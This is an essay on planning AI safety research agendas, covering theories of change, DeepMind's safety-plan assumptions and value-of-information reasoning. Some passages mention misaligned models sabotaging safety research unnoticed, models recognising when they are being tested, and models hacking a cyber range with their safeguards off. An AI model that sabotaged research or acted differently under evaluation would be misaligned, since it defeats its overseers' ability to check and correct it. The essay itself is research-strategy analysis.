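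The probability that all five links hold is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.084, or about one in twelve, even though each link has at least a 50% chance of holding. The second link connects a proxy task, which researchers can measure today, to the later goal it stands for.

Raising a link from p to 0.8 multiplies the total by 0.8/p, so the weakest links offer the largest gains. A better detector (link 1) and firmer managers (link 4) would each raise the total to 0.134. If persuading companies to give a safety officer the power to stop a model costs less than redesigning the detector, the institute should spend its next grant on persuasion, even though the detector team will be tempted to work on link 1 because that is what it knows how to do.

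This arithmetic works only if each number takes the earlier links into account. People often estimate the links separately, which goes wrong when one fact affects several of them. Suppose the company is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful company runs the detector with a chance of 0.95 and then acts on its alarms with a chance of 0.85. For a careless one, the chances are 0.45 and 0.15. The averages are 0.7 and 0.5, the same as in the table. But a company that runs the detector is probably a careful one, so the chance of both steps is

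½ (0.95 × 0.85) + ½ (0.45 × 0.15) = 0.4375,

and not 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The total rises from 0.084 to 0.105.

Dependence can also lower the total. A careful company probably has other safeguards that would have caught the lying model. Suppose the chance for the fifth link is 0.65 at a careful company and 0.95 at a careless one. The average is still 0.8, but the total falls back to about 0.088 because the detector is used mostly at careful companies, which need it least.

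A single chain also leaves out other routes. The detector has a 0.5 chance of failing its first test, in which case the institute will publish the failure. Suppose there is then a 0.2 chance that a company which had planned to rely on such a detector keeps human reviewers instead, and that they prevent the harm. This route adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Because the detector cannot both pass and fail, the two chances can be added, which gives 0.184, more than twice the original figure. A team that counted only the first chain would undervalue the experiment and might not publish a negative result.

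The number of links is also partly a matter of taste. Someone who gives every link a chance of 0.8 gets a total of 0.33 from five links and 0.11 from ten, even if both chains describe the same plan. These totals also leave out the chance that the detector does harm. Multiplying the chances is therefore a poor way to compare agendas whose chains were drawn differently, but a team can use it to see which of its own links needs attention.

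### Two templates

The best-known template for research proposals is older than the term "theory of change" in its current use. George Heilmeier ran DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, from 1975 to 1977, and wrote eight questions that the agency still uses to assess every proposed programme. They appear below as DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* orders them, with answers that the lie-detector team might give:

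1. What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon? Tell when a language model is lying.
2. How do people do it today, and what are the limits? They check a sample of the model's work by hand, which fails when the work is too long or too hard.
3. What is new, and why should it succeed? The team looks inside the model, where it expects a lie to leave a trace.
4. Who cares, and what difference would success make? Companies could check the reports of AI systems that do research for them.
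5. What are the risks? There may be no trace, or a model may learn to hide it.
6. How much will it cost? Four salaries and a share of the institute's computing budget.
7. How long will it take? Two years.
8. What are the mid-term and final "exams"? Catch lies first in small models that colleagues trained to deceive, then in a larger model that the team has never seen.

The eighth question is the most useful for an agenda, because a team that decides in advance how its work will be tested has to say what would count as failure. The fourth comes closest to asking for a theory of change, but a team can answer it well without saying who must adopt the result, what they would have to give up to do so, or what happens if they refuse.

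The X-risk sheet, which Hendrycks and Mazeika designed for researchers writing AI safety papers, focuses on these gaps. An X-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently limit humanity's long-term potential. The sheet has 15 questions, some answered in writing and others by ticking a box.

The first four questions are about the path to impact. Authors explain how the work should reduce existential risk (1), which hazards or failures it affects directly (2), and which contributing factors it affects indirectly, such as the cost of safety features (3). They then describe a future scenario in which the work could prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life (4). The notes on the first question invite authors to say what would change their minds.

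The next four questions cover reasons the research might fail to lower risk. Do the findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, lack tests on leading models, or depend on delicate settings (5)? Is it implausible that any practical system could do the task much better than people (6)? Does the approach depend on hand-built features, expert supervision or human reliability (7)? Does it trade off strongly against general capabilities or economic usefulness (8)? Hendrycks and Mazeika think that companies under competitive pressure will not use a method with a strong trade-off unless regulators make them.

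Questions 9 to 14 are about the danger that safety research makes AI more capable. Researchers explain how their work improves safety more than it improves capabilities (9) and name one way it could speed up capabilities or bring the risks closer (10). They tick boxes if the work makes progress on ordinary capabilities tasks (11), helps with general goals such as planning, reasoning or efficiency (12), studies an ability that is correlated with general intelligence or education in people (13), or improves safety by advancing capabilities (14). They can add anything else under question 15.

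A safety score can rise just because a model is better at everything. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted how accurately various models classified images against how well they detected anomalies, meaning inputs unlike anything in their training. More accurate models generally detected anomalies better. A method that raises both may therefore leave people no safer than ordinary progress would. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure both and show that safety improved by more than the gain in capability would predict.

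Together with question 8, this means that a method should not make a model much more useful, but it also should not make the model much less useful, because then nobody will adopt it. In their own completed sheet for adversarial training, Hendrycks and Mazeika tick the box for a strong trade-off. They then count the loss of accuracy in the method's favour, as evidence that it improves the balance between safety and capability, even though the same loss makes the method less attractive to companies.

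The completed examples show that the form draws out awkward facts. In the sheet for a set of text adventure games that test moral behaviour, the researchers admit that they made a common software library faster, which helps capabilities research slightly. The sheet for an anomaly-detection method mentions that totalitarian governments might use it. A fixed form also lets a critic dispute a particular answer, which is harder to do with a vague paragraph about motivation.

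Nobody appears to have published a count of completed sheets, or a comparison of research done with and without one. In 2022, a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, gave researchers a reason to complete a sheet or write something similar by offering $50,000 in prizes for papers that explained how they related to existential risk.

### Whether written theories of change help

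The best evidence comes from agriculture, where CGIAR has spent more than a decade trying to get its researchers to write good theories of change. In 2012 the ISPC complained that many of the network's programmes described their route to impact in very generic terms. It also found that much of their early research consisted of projects already under contract that managers had grouped under a new heading. The ISPC's *Cross-CRP Analysis of Theories of Change* (2017) found that the theories had greatly improved, but that most still contained little about causes and many left out important assumptions. Each programme had invented its own format, which allowed flexibility but left gaps in the logic.

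CGIAR then introduced a standard form for 32 large research initiatives. Each had to explain its theory of change with a one-page diagram and up to 500 words for the whole initiative, plus another diagram and 500 words for each part of the work. Three outside experts and a member of the Independent Science for Development Council (ISDC), which had replaced the ISPC, scored each proposal from 0 to 3 on a list of criteria. One criterion was a clear overall theory of change, including its assumptions and causal links. A score of 2 meant a good attempt that was not fully persuasive or clear.

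The first 19 proposals averaged above 2 on this criterion, but five scored below 2 (ISDC, 2021). Many left out causal links, so reviewers could not tell whether the planned work would produce the promised outcomes. The next 12 averaged below 2 (ISDC, 2022). One reviewer asked how an initiative could achieve by 2025 what earlier programmes had failed to achieve in ten years. The teams behind these 12 had received guidance that listed the first group's weaknesses, and each team had an expert to help. The lower scores do not prove that the guidance was useless, because the second group included different kinds of initiative and about half of its outside reviewers were new.

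Belcher, Bonaiuti and Thiele (2024), in *Applying Theory of Change in research program planning*, assessed how CGIAR developed its theories of change and the theories that resulted. They credit CGIAR with standardising its terms, tools and guidance, and with building theories of change into its annual reports and evaluations. But they found that many of the theories were not clear or specific enough. They blame a rushed, decentralised process during the pandemic, different ideas among staff about how research leads to development, and gaps in understanding and skill. ISDC's reviewers add that tight word limits and a heavy emphasis on impact had left too little room for the science, and that many research questions were vague.

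Belcher and colleagues recommend training in how research leads to impact, a monitoring and evaluation specialist on each design team, better templates, and more accountability for using the theory of change throughout a programme. ISDC suggested that future calls should require teams to include the hypotheses they plan to test in the theory of change. This would also help AI safety agendas, because it would tie their claims about impact to hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

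All this evidence is about the quality of documents, so a high score does not show that farmers later benefited. Every initiative had to use the form, so there was also no comparison group. Belcher and Bonaiuti, two of the three people who wrote the 2024 assessment, had also helped to write the guidance, although their verdict on it was not favourable. The safest conclusion is that a standard form does not produce clear reasoning by itself. AI safety teams should expect more difficulty than CGIAR had, because agricultural researchers can at least check whether farmers are growing a new crop.

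Smaller research groups disagree about whether writing out a theory of change is worth the time. In *Do research organisations make theory of change diagrams?*, MichaelA (2020) knew of only two research organisations that had published such a diagram, and asked others about their experience. Lukas Gloor, who had worked at a small research group, suspected that these documents are tedious to write, record what good staff already know, and are too simple to be useful. (Richard Ngo goes further and thinks the best research starts from curiosity rather than a theory of change.) Max Daniel replied that people relying on everyday judgement overlook questions that never become urgent. He had seen managers try to measure a programme's effect years after it began, when nobody had recorded the starting conditions.

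Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to measure and improve wellbeing, called the process painful but very useful. He thought that without it, each of his colleagues would have had a different plan in mind. The institute then surveyed the people it hoped to influence about what worried them about wellbeing measures and what new information would make them more likely to use them. It based its research agenda on their answers.

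## Assumptions about how AI will develop

The imaginary institute estimated a 0.6 chance that its lie detector would work on a more capable model if it worked on today's models. That estimate depends on how AI develops in the meantime: how closely the later model resembles today's, how much more it can do, and whether anyone has time to test the detector again. Many agendas don't state their assumptions about AI development, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, sets out five, with the evidence for each and the research choices that follow.

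The plan covers both misuse and misalignment. To guard against misalignment, developers first try to train a model that pursues the intended goals. In case that fails, they also monitor the model and restrict its access, as a company might with an employee it does not trust.

Samuel Albanie, who contributed mostly to the section on assumptions, discussed them with Daniel Filan in a podcast interview published in July 2025, *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. Albanie said that some of the assumptions had been implicit in the team's research, and that writing them down made the team ask when it would have to abandon them.

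### The current paradigm continues

Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm as one in which developers scale up computation and data, use learning and search to turn these into capabilities, and keep finding more efficient algorithms. They expect this paradigm to remain dominant for the foreseeable future, and examine the evidence up to 2030. The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. The research group Epoch AI looked for limits in electricity, chips, data and hardware speed, and found that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030. Investors and engineers have also committed themselves to this paradigm, and Shah and colleagues knew of no rival close to matching it.

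Much of the plan is about providing a signal of which actions are good, because a system that learns needs one. A good signal will take a lot of resources to produce, and it covers only the situations that come up in training. The plan therefore includes robust training, which adds cases that make the model fail, and monitoring, in which a system that uses few resources checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a better one.

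The assumption could fail in two ways. If progress stalls before AI becomes dangerous, much of this research will lose its relevance, but the danger it addresses will also be less pressing. If a new paradigm takes over, many of the plans will no longer fit, and Shah and colleagues say they would have to reconsider the whole approach. Evidence from 2026 counts against a stall. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took the continuing fall in loss as confirmation that this stage still produces gains.

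Albanie called the assumption "among the looser ones that we're leaning on". It would still hold if the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, were replaced, or even if developers switched to evolutionary search, but not if AI were made by uploading human brains. Filan pointed out that a looser assumption is easier to believe but justifies fewer research directions.

The plan relies on something narrower, because it concentrates on capabilities that models acquire through gradient descent, the standard method of training by many small corrections. When Filan described a hypothetical system that reasons by probability and improves with more computation, Albanie thought it would require "pretty heavy revisiting" of some parts of the plan, though ideas about oversight might carry over. DeepMind could therefore have to redo much of its research even if the assumption remained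 true.

### No human ceiling

Shah and colleagues also assume that AI will keep improving after it matches the most capable people. They found no principled reason why progress should stop at that level. By 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643, against a human record of 2882, and AlphaFold was predicting protein structures more accurately than any scientist. AI systems were also becoming more general.

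People alone cannot reliably judge work that exceeds their abilities. The plan therefore relies on amplified oversight, in which AI systems help a person see what is wrong with another system's output. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. Shah and colleagues expect AI to eventually do most of the intellectual work of AI safety.

If AI abilities could not exceed the human level, an expert could check any single piece of a system's work, and there would be less need for one model to explain another's mistakes. But the system might still produce far more work than people could read. Shah and colleagues note that human-level abilities, run at much greater speed and scale, could achieve things that people never have. Automated monitoring would therefore still be necessary.

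### Uncertain timelines

The third assumption is that nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, and that it could plausibly come by 2030. "Very capable" means at least as good as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Forecasts varied widely and changed quickly. In 2022, surveyed AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, the date given the same odds was 2047. Shah and colleagues add that forecasters have a poor record. A review of 95 predictions about AI found that experts contradicted one another and did no better than non-experts.

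DeepMind wants an "anytime" approach, using methods that a company could add to its existing training process at short notice. The main plan therefore leaves out slower work, such as mathematical theories of agents, although Shah and colleagues think others should pursue it.

The assumption that nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive would fail if people found out. The case for the theory-first research that Soares and Fallenstein proposed in 2014 would be stronger if people were confident that powerful AI was decades away, while confidence that it was a year away would rule out all slow research. Albanie said that DeepMind keeps some variety in its research because of this uncertainty, even though some of the projects would make little sense if AI advanced very quickly.

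### Accelerating research

AI systems that do AI research could help to build better AI researchers, which would then improve AI faster still. Shah and colleagues do not predict this, but think it plausible enough to plan for. They use a standard model from the economics of growth, in which A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the research effort that goes into improving it:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × I^λ / A^β

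Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, c. More efficient software then does proportionally more research, so I = cA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

If the ratio r = λ/β equals 1, the software improves exponentially. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and in the model A becomes infinite at a finite date.

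The best data come from computer chess, where researchers estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1. In several other fields the median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model's results are too optimistic in that it leaves out the computation that experiments need, and too cautious in that it assumes nobody adds chips.

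Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help little in small training runs but much more in large ones, so some apparent progress in software comes from larger runs. He thinks this only slightly weakens the case for acceleration, based on his guess about how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

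If AI development accelerated, people would have little time to notice and fix new problems, so safety researchers would need AI's help to keep up. DeepMind's plan does not make automated safety research its main goal. Filan contrasted it with *The Checklist*, a post by Anthropic's Sam Bowman that Filan read as centred on automation. Albanie replied that the same strategy is implicit in DeepMind's plan, which would focus on automation if development sped up.

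If AI accelerated AI research, alignment would become more important as the first line of defence. A well-aligned model would try to align its successor. Monitoring and access limits could stop a misaligned model from causing severe harm, but they would not make it do good safety research, and people might not be able to tell when it was sabotaging the work. Without acceleration, companies would have more time to check each result and less reason to risk relying on a misaligned model for this work.

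### Approximate continuity

The last assumption is that general AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps *relative to their inputs*, which are computation, data and research effort. This is easy to misread, and Filan said he misunderstood it at first. The assumption does not limit how fast capabilities can grow in calendar time. If automated researchers did ten years of work in one year, capabilities could advance by ten years' worth and the assumption would still hold.

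The evidence that AI will develop without large jumps comes partly from other technologies, where such jumps are rare when many people are already working to improve something. Broad measures of AI performance have also been fairly predictable. In one study, researchers forecast a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computation. Performance on individual tasks is less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 per cent accuracy in one step.

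Continuous progress allows DeepMind to test its methods on each generation of models and correct them before the next. It also justifies limiting the plan to what AI might do over the next few increases in scale and deferring superintelligence, because DeepMind expects warning signs to come first. Some surprises are tolerable if they are not too large, frequent or general. As surprises become harder to predict, developers need wider safety margins, and eventually no company could maintain adequate ones.

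Filan asked how anyone could keep testing and correcting if each generation of AI lasted only days. Albanie answered that the checks would become more frequent, that AI would do much of the work, and that progress would have to stop if the developer still could not show that it was safe to continue. This last step assumes that companies would stop, which is not one of the five assumptions, and a company with competitors close behind might not.

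### Signposts and hedges

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. A planner lists the assumptions behind a plan, including those that nobody wrote down. She picks out the ones that the plan depends on heavily and that plausible events could make fail during its life. For each, she names signposts, which are events or measurements that would indicate that it is failing or likely to fail. She then looks for shaping actions, which make failure less likely, and hedging actions, which prepare for it.

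Applied to DeepMind's five assumptions, the method might give the following results.

| Assumption | Signpost of failure | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | A system that barely relies on learning matches leading models on a broad range of tasks | Fund some theory that applies however a system is built |
| No human ceiling | Scores level off near those of the best experts in many fields, although developers keep adding computation | Keep training human reviewers |
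| Uncertain timelines | Forecasts made by different methods converge on a few years | Keep both quick and slow projects going |
| Research may accelerate | AI does most AI research, but progress does not speed up | Make sure people can still do safety research themselves |
| Approximate continuity | A new model beats forecasts made from smaller ones by a wide margin on many tasks | Agree in advance who can halt a release, and on what evidence |

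The plan depends on the second assumption, which is unlikely to fail because AI has already surpassed the best people in several fields. The plan also depends on continuity, the assumption that AI will improve without large, sudden jumps. That assumption could plausibly fail, and the plan has no alternative if it does.

Shah and colleagues already include parts of this method. They set aside the risk that a model's goals will change as it learns during use, because models were poor at that kind of learning, but they recommend watching for improvement as a signpost. They say less about acceleration, although Filan suggested that checking whether acceleration had begun might be one of the most useful things to do. Albanie agreed that the question was important but said the document did not cover it in much detail.

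A signpost also has to remain measurable. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) bases this result on tests of public models.

Companies could shape AI development by limiting the size of each step. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Companies would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning,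 the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could therefore stay below a limit on loss while its models became much more capable.

### Testing continuity against 2026

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models and measure loss on code from the company's codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

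The continuity assumption is about inputs, but the graph plots loss against dates, so what looks like a violation may not be one. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown, so either OpenAI's inputs surged, which would be consistent with the assumption, or each unit of input began to achieve more, which would count against it.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, argues for a surge. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and much more computation within a few months. gw offers this as the explanation to beat and does not claim to know that it is true. If it is true, continuity survives, but the safety plan still has a problem. The research effort built up gradually and its effects arrived together, so a team that tested each new model would have seen little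 change for two years and then a great deal.

Loss is also a poor measure of general capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. For open-weight models, Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier.

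Broader measures show an earlier and gentler change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A fourth measure, based on programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a continuing thread by a pseudonymous writer, finds that the speed of frontier progress roughly doubled in 2024 and has stayed roughly constant since. A change of speed is easier to prepare for than a jump, although Shah and colleagues would count a drastic enough acceleration relative to inputs as a jump.

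A proper test would plot a broad capability index against all the inputs, which is difficult even with access to a company's records. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data increased efficiency 12-fold, and better models only 3.7-fold. An analyst who counted computation but not data quality would see a jump where there was none.

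The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) cyber range results are harder to reconcile with the plan. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that researchers use to test whether an AI system can break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest range in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model first beat another, much easier range only in April 2026.

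Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but with its safeguards off, no security team watching, and a head start from a setup error. The results therefore do not show how easily someone could use the public version against a real company.

They do show a change from complete failure to reliable success on one task, which is what "not too large" was supposed to exclude. This may be partly because the range counts only complete success. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get every one right. A model with a 0.75 chance at each step finishes 0.3 per cent of the time, and one with a 0.99 chance finishes 82 per cent of the time. Steady improvement at each step can therefore look like a jump in the overall result. Shah and colleagues discuss this explanation but admit that people often care about the overall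 result. For example, a successful attack on a company's network does the same harm even if the attacker's skill improved smoothly.

The results also do not show how much more computation and research went into the Astra models than into Sol, so they cannot refute continuity as Shah and colleagues define it. They cover only one area of ability, while the assumption is about general capabilities. But continuity matters to the plan mainly because it is supposed to let people foresee what the next models will do. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected its range to hold "for a lot longer". The assumption may well be true, but in this case it did not provide the foresight that the plan needs.

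The plan also needs tests that show how a model would behave in real use. METR's *Notes* include a November 2026 study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell which kind of test they were in, often because something in the environment looked fake. Even if capabilities grow smoothly, a developer may learn less from each round of alignment testing than from the last.

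### Beliefs and bets

An agenda's assumptions can be claims its researchers believe or possibilities they prepare for. Shah and colleagues believe that AI can surpass people and that the current paradigm will continue for some years. They consider it plausible that AGI will arrive by 2030 and that research will accelerate, without calling either probable, and they prepare for both because being unprepared would be very harmful. An agenda can also assume a condition that its researchers think unlikely, as some do when they work on AGI designed like a human brain.

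Evidence affects an assumption and a bet differently. If the chance that the current paradigm continues fell from 90 to 30 per cent, DeepMind would need a new plan. If the chance of AGI by 2030 fell from 30 to 10 per cent, it would still want methods it could use at short notice, because a 10 per cent chance of needing them and not having them is too high. To undermine a bet, evidence would have to show that the condition is almost impossible, or that the work would not help even if the condition came true.

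Shah and colleagues assume that AI will develop continuously, partly because they think the evidence for this is fairly strong and partly because they consider it infeasible to prepare for arbitrary jumps. The second is a good reason to plan for continuous development, where preparation can work, but it does not make continuous development more likely. Of the two reasons, only the evidence therefore helps a reader judge how safe the plan would make people.

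### Agendas that only appear to agree

Suppose the imaginary institute recommends a three-month review of every new model before a company lets it do research. The institute's director and a DeepMind researcher could both agree that AI will advance without sudden jumps. The director means that models won't change much in three months. The researcher means that they won't change much for a given amount of computation and research, and expects that automation might produce several generations of models in those three months. Their plans are compatible as long as progress is slow, but if it speeds up, the company will have replaced each model before its review ends.

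Two groups can also mean different things by "the current paradigm continues". DeepMind relies on that assumption, and a team that studies individual neurons in transformers might too. If companies switched to another learning architecture, DeepMind's assumption would still be true, but the neuron team might have to start again.

Teams can also overestimate how much their plans differ. DeepMind's plan and *The Checklist* have different stated aims, but on Albanie's account they would recommend much the same work if AI research accelerated. Teams can check how much their plans differ by describing the same future in some detail, such as one in which AI does most AI research and new models appear every month, and comparing what each team would do on the first day.

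## How uncertainties set research priorities

When two teams compare what they would do in the same imagined future, they usually find more disagreements than anyone has the staff to settle. A crux is a question whose answer would change which research someone thinks worth doing. Decision theory offers a way to estimate the value of answering it.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected value of the best choice made after learning the answer, minus that of the best choice made now. If s is a possible answer, P(s) its probability, d a research direction, and U(d, s) what that direction pays when the answer is s, then

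value of information = Σₛ P(s) × max_d U(d, s) − max_d Σₛ P(s) × U(d, s).

In the first term the researcher picks the best direction for each answer. In the second she must pick one direction before she knows.

Suppose the director of the imaginary institute can fund only one direction next year. Direction A, the lie detector, produces 10 units of value if the lies of capable models leave an internal trace, and 0 if they don't. Direction B, spot checks, produces 4 either way. If she gives the trace a probability of 0.5, A has an expected value of 5, so she would choose A. If she could learn the answer first, she would choose A half the time and get 10, and B the other half and get 4. That averages 7, so the answer is worth 2. At a probability of 0.9, A has an expected value of 9, and knowing the answer would raise this only to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, so the answer is worth 0.4. A pilot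 study that uses resources that could otherwise produce 1 unit is therefore worth running only in the first case.

The answer is worth most, 2.4, when the probability is 0.4, where A and B look equally good. The best question to study is therefore the one the decision depends on, which may not be the one the director feels least sure about. An answer that wouldn't change her choice is worth nothing. If A had a value of 5 even without a trace, she would choose A whatever she learned, so whether the trace exists would be an interesting question but not a crux.

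Real experiments can also give wrong answers. Suppose the pilot is right 80 per cent of the time. If the director starts at 0.5, a negative result lowers her probability to 0.2 and she switches to B, so the pilot is worth 1, half as much as one that is always right. If she starts at 0.9, a negative result lowers it only to about 0.69. A is then still worth 6.9 against 4 for B, so she would choose A whatever the result, and the pilot is worth nothing to her. Teams that are confident in their approach often run experiments of this kind, where even a negative result would not change their plans.

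The result might still change someone else's mind. A colleague who gives the trace a probability of 0.2 prefers spot checks, and knowing the answer for certain is worth 1.2 to her. The question is a crux for both of them, so they have a reason to test it together. But if she prefers spot checks because she thinks no company would ever run a lie detector, even a successful pilot won't settle their disagreement.

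### Drawing agendas as a graph

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew a diagram of the main disagreements about AI risk and how they depend on one another. A team led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander then tried to turn it into a quantitative model. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a map of hypotheses that the team based on a literature review and talks with experts, and built in software that accepts probability estimates.

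Each node in the map is a hypothesis, an agenda or an outcome. An arrow from one node to another means that information about the first should change the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, whether advanced AI will act as an agent affects how likely it is to modify itself or design successors. That affects how fast AI might improve, and so the chance of a catastrophe. The team wanted users to enter their own estimates and see how the return on an alignment strategy would change if, say, hardware improved faster. That would have let people work out the value of information for a real research decision.

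The MTAIR team modelled iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) in the most detail, because its proponents had published more about their assumptions than most. In IDA, a person answers hard questions by splitting them among many copies of an AI assistant (amplification). Developers then train a new assistant to give the same answers by itself (distillation), and the person repeats the process with copies of the new assistant. If each round preserves the person's intentions, the assistants should become more capable without becoming misaligned. The team counted IDA as a success only if three conditions held.

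1. IDA research wins a race against capability research. The model has a date by which the research is good enough, which depends on investment and luck, and another by which somebody builds AGI. An alarming event could speed up safety work in the last years and gain some time.
2. IDA is competitive with other ways of building AGI. Training must not be prohibitively expensive, the finished system must run about as well as its rivals, and a team of aligned assistants must be able to reach any level of ability that a single system could.
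3. The training objective is right, in the sense that every model which does as well as possible on it at least tries to do what its overseer wants.

Because all three conditions are necessary, the value of settling one depends on the other two. Suppose IDA is worth 100 if it succeeds, an alternative is worth 10 regardless, and someone gives the second and third conditions a chance of 0.5 each. If the chance of winning the race is 0.6, IDA has an expected value of 15. Learning whether the objective is right would raise the expected value to 20, because they could switch to the alternative if it is wrong, so the answer is worth 5. If the chance of winning is only 0.1, IDA is worth at most 5 even with the right objective. They would then choose the alternative whatever the answer, so learning it is worth nothing. Someone who expects to lose the race should therefore look for a faster plan before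 seeking theorems about the objective.

The modellers could not represent several things that matter for choosing research. They treated success as all or nothing, and did not know how to credit an agenda that missed its goal but produced useful insights or helped another agenda succeed. They were unsure how long any agenda would take, and which part of the alignment problem IDA was meant to solve, since a good objective does not guarantee that a trained model will pursue it. Interpretability was the hardest to represent, because several approaches use it as a component and the map gave each agenda a mostly separate path to impact.

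Some of this was due to the limits of the software diagram, which the team called a work in progress. The more troubling finding was that many agendas still had an unclear theory of impact, and for some, so little had been published about what success would look like that the team did not model them. Meyer's 2025 thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, uses language models to extract formal probabilistic models from written arguments. This could save much of the labour of drawing such maps, but it can't extract a path to impact that the researchers never wrote down.

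### A bet that states its conditions

The MTAIR team asked readers to name the cruxes for their own agendas. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AGI designed like the human brain, sent a reply that other researchers could copy. His work is useful mainly if three things are true: human intelligence comes mostly from learning algorithms in the brain that people can understand, people will reverse-engineer or reinvent those algorithms and build AGI with them, and this will happen before anyone builds AGI another way.

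He then gave two acceptable results. One is a design or training plan that lets programmers reliably set a brain-like AGI's motivation and keep it from drifting. The other is a demonstration that no such plan exists, which would at least be a reason to discourage that kind of AI and encourage alternatives. He said his agenda depended on whether AI development was heading toward brain-like AGI, but hardly on when it would arrive. He took no position on how exactly a badly motivated system would cause a catastrophe.

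A reader asked Byrnes whether he had chosen to work on brain-like AGI because it would be easier to align. He said no, and doubted that researchers should put extra effort into futures where safety turns out to be easy. He chose it because of the relative probability of the different paths and because few people were working on this one. Yet he had written earlier that the relative probability of brain-like AGI and AGI resembling existing machine learning was probably not very relevant to the decision, because "we should just do both". These remarks are consistent if he was explaining his own career choice to the reader and had earlier been writing about the field as a whole. A field with enough people can work on both paths, so knowing which will come first matters less to the field than to a single researcher who has to choose.

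Byrnes's statement is weaker on when to stop. When asked how anyone could establish that no safe design exists, he replied that he knew of no method except to keep trying and failing to find one, and to hope that the obstacles became clearer. His third condition is easier to check, and it looks less likely in 2026 than when he wrote because companies have made so much progress with language models. He would be justified in continuing if he still gives it a modest chance and few others are doing the work. A reader who thinks the chance is now close to zero can identify this condition as the one that has failed.

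### When researchers disagree about the crux

The MTAIR team had much more trouble with MIRI's research on highly reliable agent designs (HRAD), the theory of agents that Soares and Fallenstein had put at the centre of their 2014 agenda. HRAD includes decision theory and reasoning about logical facts that an agent has not yet worked out. Researchers had argued for years over whether this work deserved priority. In 2018, Richard Ngo used the name "realism about rationality" for the view in dispute, that intelligence is more like momentum, which has an exact theory, than biological fitness, which does not. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, people disagreed even about what the disagreement was.

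Rice, a member of the MTAIR team, described three possible "worlds" in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020), each with a different argument for research on highly reliable agent designs (HRAD) and a different point that critics would have to attack. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) added a fourth, more modest argument.

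| Argument | What the research has to produce | What a critic might dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some understanding that helps with safety | Little, but the argument gives no reason to rank HRAD above other work |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts of reasoning and agency, even without an exact theory | Whether inexact concepts can help with systems built by machine learning |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned system from the ground up | Whether such a theory exists |
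| Prediction | A theory that predicts roughly how any agent will behave, however people built it | Whether any theory could cover arbitrary systems |

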